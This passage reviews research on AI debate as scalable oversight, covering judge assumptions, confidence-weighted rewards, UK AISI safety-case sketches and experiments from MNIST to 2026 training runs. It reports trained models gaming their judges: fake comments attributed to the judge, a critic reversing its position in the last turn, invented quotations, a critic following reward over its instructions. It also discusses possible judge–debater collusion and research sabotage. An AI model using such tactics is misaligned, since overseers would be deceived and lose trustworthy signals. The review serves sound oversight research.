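Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. This makes judging much easier, because the judge doesn't have to weigh two long arguments. If the judge finds strong evidence that a debater has lied, that debater loses, and if both debaters agree on something, the judge can treat it as true.

The theory can hold even if this assumption is false. If judges prefer perfect honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half of the time, honesty is the best strategy, however they judge debates between two liars. But a model in training doesn't start out perfectly honest. It needs to earn more reward as it becomes more honest, and Barnes and colleagues worried that this might not happen when one verdict decides the whole debate. A debater who goes from ten lies to two may still lose every time,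 because the opponent has to expose only one.

One reader replied that the rule could work if the first debater caught lying loses. Suppose that in each round Alice has a 30 percent chance of telling a lie that Bob can expose, and Bob has a 10 percent chance of telling one that Alice can expose. Alice gets caught first about 73 percent of the time and Bob about 19 percent. The rest of the time, both are caught in the same round. Alice would then benefit from lying less, even if she still lied sometimes. The reader added that this depends on judges not rewarding debaters for nitpicking irrelevant points.

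Treating whatever the debaters agree on as true is also risky if they are copies of one model. They may share a mistaken belief, in which case neither objects to it and the judge never examines it.

### Rewards that reflect the judge's confidence

One way to reduce the damage from a doubtful verdict is to make the rewards smaller when the judge is less sure. In the discussion of judging, Vanessa Kosoy proposed that the judge give a probability p1 that the first answer is correct and p2 that the second is. The first debater gets p1 − p2 and the second gets p2 − p1. If the judge gives 75 and 25 percent, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. If the judge is almost undecided, at 55 and 45 percent, they are 0.1 and −0.1.

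The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes training debaters who can support factual claims with evidence, such as links to papers or code that the judge can run. In this training, a judge who is 75 percent confident in one side gives that side a small reward and the other a small penalty. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a similar idea as an open problem, asking whether training would improve if answers from more confident human raters counted for more.

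abramdemski objected that under Kosoy's rule, two debaters who give the same answer get no reward or penalty, so training could stall before they find a good one. Kosoy replied that a reward of zero is still less than the maximum of 1, so the algorithm has a reason to keep exploring. Kosoy was more worried that as the answers improve, judges would get used to giving high scores and stop checking the arguments.

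Graded rewards help when judges know that they are unsure. A judge who is confidently wrong still gives nearly the full reward to the wrong side. Graded rewards also encourage debaters to make the judge as confident as possible, whether or not the evidence justifies it. Anthropic's 2023 design, in which the judge evaluates the whole argument, also trains the judge on questions with known answers, which could remove some systematic errors, at least for similar questions.

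### What a safety case has to assume about judges

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent trained through debate. In their scenario, a company uses the agent for its own AI research, in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, then the company resets the datacentre.

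UK AISI's version of the sketch expects random judging errors to wash out during training, so it concentrates on systematic ones. It requires two limits:

- The human judges must not be systematically wrong too often.
- The model that imitates them must not systematically differ from them too often.

The two kinds of error can add up. If people are consistently wrong about 2 percent of claims and the model misrepresents their judgment on another 1 percent, the training signal could be wrong about up to 3 percent.

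Researchers could test the first limit with trial debates. In mathematics, they can compare the judges' decisions with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse in other subjects. Where there are no known answers, researchers can only check whether the decisions look reasonable and whether they show familiar biases. The sketch also doesn't specify how much error is acceptable.

The second limit could fail if the model standing in for the judges deliberately misrepresents them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. UK AISI hopes to rule this out by showing that the model isn't capable of it, since a judge doesn't need superhuman abilities. That argument may not work for more capable judges. UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

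The company would use the final paper only if it passed every one of several debates. Suppose a bad paper passes a debate 20 percent of the time and a good one 90 percent. If the results are independent, the bad paper passes five out of five debates about once in 3,000 tries, and the good one does so 59 percent of the time. But if the bad paper contains a claim that judges always get wrong, it may easily pass all five.

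The sketch treats each remaining mistake as if it had the worst possible effect, and argues that serious harm would take many of them. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being bad, and sabotaging the research takes ten bad actions. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. That calculation no longer applies if one blind spot lets through ten bad actions together.

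For this reason, the argument covers only settings where a few mistakes can't do much damage. In those settings, a wrong verdict is one bad training signal among many, and the company can outweigh it with further training. Relying on one verdict for an irreversible decision would be much riskier.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a more direct defence for cases where judges have blind spots but nobody knows where. It keeps the rules of debate but also lets Bob mark a limited share of possible claims, called ε (for example, 1 percent), as ones he doesn't trust the judge to decide. When the debate reaches a marked claim, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

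Suppose Alice has found a false claim that judges always accept. Bob can now mark that claim and reject it himself. But he can also mark true claims, so Alice needs an argument that still holds whichever 1 percent of claims he rejects. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists. As with the protocols for obfuscated arguments, fragile arguments lose even when they are true.

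Bob distrusts too many claims to write them all down, so the system saves a copy of him, called Cliff, after he has seen the original question. Whenever the debate reaches a claim, Cliff says whether to reject the judge's answer, and the system then resets him. It also tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many answers. Cliff would have to think through many possible claims in advance, and UK AISI has no clear way to avoid this.

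Human judges may be right about 99 percent of the questions they normally get but wrong about most of the claims they judge in debates, because trained debaters could take nearly all their final claims from the 1 percent that judges get wrong. Researchers can see which claims trained debaters use, but they would still have to assume that judges are reliable on most of them.

Bob can also get too much power if he may overrule the judge on a fixed share of ordinary questions. One commenter compared the judge to a machine that answers whether computer programs ever stop running. The questions relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of all such questions, so Bob could overrule every answer that mattered. Similarly, if the limit is 1 percent of ordinary questions and fewer than 1 percent concern a particular contract, Bob could overrule every answer about that contract. If the limit instead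 applied to the 625 final claims in one argument, counted equally, he could overrule only six.

Another commenter asked how to choose ε when there are no correct answers to compare the judges with. According to the reply, researchers could have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions to see how often the original judges were wrong. They could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The person who replied conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It would base ε on how much caution the developers can accept, which may have little to do with how often their judges are wrong.

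## What have experiments shown about judges who see only a small part?

In most debate experiments, the judge reads everything the debaters write. In a few, the judge saw only part of the evidence, and the debaters narrowed the dispute to one claim in only two of those described here. Results from one kind may not carry over to another, because a judge who gets lost in a long transcript might do well with a single claim, or might misread the claim without the transcript.

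### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The first debate experiment used images rather than language. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using only a few pixels of each image. This network judged debates between two search programs, which saw the whole image and claimed that it showed different digits. The debaters took turns revealing pixels, four or six in total, and the judge then chose between the two digits. The debaters tried out thousands of continuations before each move, so they played close to their best.

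With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. The test was hard for the honest debater because the liar could try all nine wrong digits on each image and needed only one to work, so a judge who flipped a coin would almost never have given the honest debater the win.

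Much of the improvement came from making the liar name a digit at the start. In another version, the liar didn't have to name one and won whenever the judge picked any wrong digit. The table shows how often the honest debater won in each version.

| Pixels | Who moved last | Liar made no commitment | Liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Liar | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Honest debater | 68.4% | 86.7% |
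| 6 | Liar | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Without a commitment, moving last was worth 14 to 17 percentage points to the honest debater. With one, it was worth only about 3.

This wasn't recursive debate, because the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel and the judge never ruled on a smaller claim. The rules also let the debaters reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest debater couldn't refute the lie that a 5 was an 8 by pointing to the gap where an 8 would have ink. Most of the successful lies were that a digit was an 8 or a 9.

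Irving and colleagues also built a game for people that comes closer to narrowing a dispute to one claim. Two players see a photo of a cat or a dog and argue in words about which animal it shows, before a judge who can't see the photo. Each player may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says the green is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally and reported no win rates.

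### A judge who is one fact short

Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned the pixel game into a mathematical model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. The answer to a question depends on a list of facts, and each debater can reveal N of them. Everything the debaters reveal is true, and the judge updates correctly on it. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the debate always gives the right answer, because the honest debater can reveal all of them.

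Debate can fail completely when the answer depends on just one more fact than each debater can reveal. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on, and each debater can reveal nine facts. The honest debater reveals the positions of nine switches, while the dishonest debater reveals only irrelevant facts and never mentions the tenth switch. The judge still has only a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, because the answer depends on the tenth switch.

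A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that sounds serious, so that the honest debater has to use a turn to explain why it doesn't matter. If some problems take several turns to answer, the judge may run out of patience before hearing the main argument.

These results don't apply directly to recursive debate because the debaters in the model can only reveal facts. They can't say "five of the first seven switches are on" and then defend that claim. In the prime-counting debate, claims like this let the judge ignore most of the numbers. Kovařík and Carey expect such claims and commitments to be critical to debate's success. So their model is a better guide to judges who see raw fragments of evidence than to judges who see a well-chosen claim.

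The model also suggests a way to check a debate without knowing the correct answers: run it again with the speaking order reversed. If this changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. In the model, the error is at least half of the largest advantage a debater can get from speaking second.

### Human debates without a score

The OpenAI physics debates are the only experiment here in which people judged the last round of a recursive debate. Barnes and colleagues set a target of more than 90 percent correct verdicts but reported no success rate to compare with it.

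The number is missing partly because of how the team worked. They ran debates among themselves, looked for a dishonest strategy that won, changed the rules to stop it, and repeated the process. They planned to wait until the debates worked reliably before scaling up, choosing harder questions and offering a bounty for breaking the rules. This is a good way to find problems, and it exposed ambiguity and obfuscated arguments. But the rules kept changing, and the team never compared judges who saw only the last round with judges who saw everything.

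Barnes and colleagues added that even a good result might not carry over to debaters more skilled than any human. They thought it would be very hard to become confident about that.

### A different judge for every step

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) tested judges who saw even less. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and the sub-claims with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

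Each judge saw one step and said how likely its claim was to be true, without seeing the review or the other steps. At least four people judged each step. An argument passed only if every step passed based on the combined judgements. Nobody chose a path through the argument, so the experiment tested splitting up an argument but not recursing on one claim.

| What the argument contained | Accuracy | Share of true claims accepted |
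|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 55% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 69% | 42% |

Since 25 of the 49 claims were false, rejecting all of them would have been 51 percent accurate. The last two rows differ by about two claims, and Ought says the results don't show whether that difference is real. The researchers also picked the best cut-offs for each row after seeing the data. With two other settings, the accuracy of the largest arguments was 59 and 55 percent.

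The judges accepted so few true claims partly because every step of an argument had to pass. The largest arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If each step of a sound argument has a 90 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, an argument of that length passes about 64 percent of the time. In a recursive debate, the judge rules on one step instead of four, which avoids this problem but makes the result depend on which step the debaters choose.

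Ought's account of the mistakes is more useful than the scores. With one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One of the false claims was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The sub-claims were that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese Communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. These seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing from the review. The honest debater in the pixel game had the same difficulty showing that something was missing.

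In another case, the claim was that a film features high-school activists. The review calls them "kids" and "brats", which seems to support the claim. Other passages make clear that the activists are immature adults, and that one is a college graduate, but these passages were hard to condense into a 200-character quotation.

Ought proposed letting rebuttals be claims with their own support. The OpenAI rules already allowed objections of this kind, so a debater could have said that no sub-claim mentions what the reviewer was glad about. This would probably have helped with the film banned in China. It would help less with the activists, because the judge might need most of the review to understand what "kids" means.

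### Judges who see only quotations

In several later experiments, the debaters could read a story and the judge couldn't. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and the debaters could show the judge evidence from the passage. None of these debates narrowed the dispute to one claim, so the judge saw the whole debate, though only a small part of the story.

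The first tests had only one or two turns of debate and didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a later experiment that used stronger debaters, including half of New York University's debate team. The judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. In the same research, debate had no such benefit when GPT-4 did the debating.

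Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the benefit seems to come from debaters finding the right quotation. Finding quotations is useful for long documents, but it is a different skill from breaking down reasoning that the judge can't follow. Debate's advantage here may therefore not show that judges can manage with a small part of an argument.

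### Small models in a recursive game

Guan and Hou ran the most direct test of recursion with AI systems. They trained language models on QuALITY questions to play prover-estimator debate, in which the prover splits up claims and the estimator gives each part a probability. When the debate reached a simple enough claim, a stronger AI model checked it several times, and the majority of its answers decided the verdict. Both players began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, though Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 and 8 billion.

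The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 throughout training, with no clear upward trend. This is a poor result because the estimator learned directly from the stronger model's labels for the sub-claims, which would be too expensive to collect from humans. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimates stayed close to 50 percent at every level, even though the estimator could see the passage.

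The first sub-claim in that debate also didn't represent the claim above it, and the final claim had no direct connection to the first sub-claim. A correct ruling on the final claim was therefore very weak evidence about the answer to the original question. No rule for choosing between sub-claims can fix this, because none of the available sub-claims would settle the question.

Guan and Hou's data don't establish their claim that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and a measure of how far training had moved it from the original model barely changed, so it seems to have learned almost nothing. The models were far weaker than current ones, and training the largest for 120 iterations took four days on the available hardware.

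The debates were also too shallow to test most of the theory. Guan and Hou planted no hidden flaws and didn't measure obfuscation. They describe a comparison with ordinary recursive debate, where a challenger picks the sub-claim, but give no results for it, so we can't tell whether the estimator made the debates better or worse. A current model would probably split a claim about a short story much more coherently, and the experiment would be worth repeating with one.

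### Training with a judge who reads everything

The larger training experiments of 2026 used stronger models but no recursion. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Alice solves mathematics problems and Bob criticises her solutions. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the validation problems itself, and Alice soon exceeded that rate.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the same judge read her solutions without a critique. In the other, a program rewarded her for matching the known answers, which shows roughly how well she could do with perfect supervision.

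| How Alice got her rewards | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critiques | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. A gain of two percentage points is small, but the results after the peak matter more. As training went on, Alice's accuracy fell without Bob but stayed close to its best with him. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that stays accurate even if they train too long.

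Without a critic, Alice learned to put comments in her solutions that were falsely attributed to the judge or to Bob. She was doing this about 90 percent of the time by 30 percent of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice didn't learn to write fake comments, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

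Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when the judge rejected them, and he came to follow the reward instead of the instructions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Some of his objections were about steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

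The same pressure helped debate when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice did so at first, but soon learned during training to ignore the instruction and reached a similar peak accuracy. This was a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a learned goal.

The length limits on critiques, which ranged from 50 to 150 words, are a crude way to reduce the judge's reading, and they kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Recursion is meant to avoid this trade-off by giving a disputed point its own round.

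Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Training with this judge worked better when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, reaching nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. The reply did not help the normal judge. When the weak judge saw only one critique, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and made accusations.

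Three smaller results from the same work bear on whether narrowing would help:

- The researchers tried training Alice, without a critic, to write her solutions as short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell quickly. Small steps are apparently not enough when nobody is looking for the false one.
- Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when he trained on the correct labels. He was much slower at learning to convince the judge of what he knew.
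- The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. A mistake in her reasoning didn't settle that, because flawed reasoning can end in the right answer, so the judge might have to solve the whole problem anyway.

A recursive rule would spare the judge this work, because one proven mistake would decide the debate, even if Alice's answer was right.

### Winning in the last turn

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time and had more trouble with the critic. They also trained one model to write solutions and criticise them, but their mathematics problems were easier. Kenton and colleagues think this is why they had to limit how much the model could reason. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model than the debaters.

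The solutions became more accurate during training. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the known answers. The judge's decisions got worse, however, especially after the first 50 training steps in the version where each side spoke twice and the critic spoke last. The critic learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the other side could no longer answer. This also misled a stronger judge, though more slowly.

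Accuracy could still rise even when the judge rejected most correct solutions, presumably because better solutions were slightly more likely to be accepted. These plots come from one run of each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The tactic depends on being free to change position at the end. In the pixel game, moving last mattered much less once the liar had committed to a digit. A recursive rule that limited the last turn to an objection already in dispute would probably block this tactic, because the critic couldn't approve a solution and later attack all of it. The critic could still save an exaggerated argument about the remaining claim for the end, unless both sides wrote their final statements at the same time.

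In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied longer debates without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers could then calculate how accurate the solutions would be if each player picked the response most likely to win. This took about 52,500 responses and $500 per question, so the main test had only 28 questions.

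On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. Giving the model the same amount of extra text for thinking, without debate, worked less well. On proofs in Lean, however, the reply lowered accuracy and extra thinking helped more. A "deeper" debate in this experiment has more turns about the same complete solution. Arcadia Alignment lists recursive splitting into simpler sub-claims as future work.

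Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from picking the most persuasive critiques instead of ordinary ones. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, report that debate did no better than the judge alone when the critic didn't learn alongside Alice. The most likely explanation is that picking the best of 10 or 20 responses puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run does. Harder questions might also reveal a difference.

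One of Arcadia Alignment's observations is a good argument for narrowing. To save money, the researchers turned off the model's private reasoning, so the judge saw all of the critics' reasoning. Critics often raised several supposed flaws and rejected them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had little reason to believe them. A judge who saw only the final objection wouldn't know about the false starts.

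### When does a critic help a weak judge?

A critic can help only if it knows something that the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues tested this without training, using code and logic puzzles, in debates where the critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics to these tests. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and subjects, though none of the debates recursed.

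| Subject | Debater and judge | Gain in the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 10.9 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 10.8 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 7.6 points |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 5.0 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 2.5 points |

In the other three combinations, the gains were at most 1.5 points and could have been due to chance. Debate tended to help when the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's statements instead of summarising them.

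One of the five gains, for gpt-oss on mathematics, does not show that debate helped the judge. A judge who saw only the solution scored 0.750 on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally, and the score after a full debate was 0.746. Debate beat consultancy there because hearing a one-sided defence made the judge worse.

The judges may also have been trusting the critic without checking much. With the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, so misplaced trust doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from judges accepting a better-informed critic's answer without checking it. A narrow final claim might help, because a judge who can't check a whole program may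 be able to check one line of it. The experiment didn't test this. Turns after the first critique made almost no difference in the experiment.

Debate helped human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across five experiments, 507 people answered questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main test, they chose between two statements, read a complete debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy did not really change (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after).

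The judges started below 50 percent at least partly because the researchers wanted about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Correcting some of those beliefs is an achievement, but 57.6 percent is not far above guessing and far below the 90 percent that the OpenAI team wanted. Groups whose members cast weighted votes did best, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although this could be chance. Reading both sides in full may make a judge less accurate, but the study doesn't show whether judging only a single disputed claim would have been safer.

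### The missing experiment

The table sorts these studies by what the judge saw.

| Study | What the judge saw | Did the debate recurse on one claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, digits | Four or six pixels | No |
| Ought | One step of an argument | No, judges rated every step |
| *Empirical Progress on Debate* | A debate about a hidden story | No |
| Barnes and colleagues | The last round, with earlier rounds for context | Yes |
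| Guan and Hou | The final claim | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, Arcadia Alignment, Elasky and colleagues, Carro and colleagues | The whole exchange | No |

The two recursive experiments don't show how much narrowing helps, because one has no success rate and in the other the models couldn't split claims properly. The remaining studies show that an opponent can help a judge. Recursive debate needs this to work, but these studies don't show whether judging only one claim is enough.

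A better experiment would use debaters who can follow the arguments they are defending. Researchers would take long arguments with known answers, such as correctness arguments for programs, and plant one flaw in half of them. They would run debates with zero, one, two and four rounds of recursion. Three groups of judges would rule on the same debates. One group would see only the final claim, another would also see the earlier rounds, and the third would read everything. Any difference between the groups would then come from what they had read.

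The researchers should also point out the flaw to only some of the honest debaters, so they can separate how hard it is to find a flaw from how hard it is to explain it. The sound arguments are just as important, because a judge who rejects everything would catch every planted flaw.

The overall success rate wouldn't show whether failures came from the debaters or the judges. Suppose judges who see only the final claim catch 72 percent of the flawed arguments. This could happen because the debaters reach the flaw 80 percent of the time and the judges recognise it 90 percent of those times, or because the debaters always reach it and the judges recognise it 72 percent of the time. Better rules for choosing sub-claims would help if debaters were missing the flaw, while clearer final claims or better judges would help if judges were failing to recognise it. Researchers would also have to check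 whether the final claim still meant what the debaters had been arguing about.

The number of debates needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. By a standard calculation, telling 90 percent accuracy from 70 percent takes about 60 debates in each group, while telling it from 85 percent takes almost 700. At ten minutes per verdict, the larger number means about 115 hours of human judging for each combination of depth and reading condition, so a first version of the experiment would probably look for large differences or use AI judges.

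Planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones a model learns to hide, so some of the dishonest debaters should build their own arguments. The researchers would also have to repeat the tests during training, since both Bob and the critic in Wells and colleagues' experiment behaved very differently by the end. Guan and Hou recommend starting with final claims that a program can check, and making sure before any training that the models can split a claim into relevant parts.
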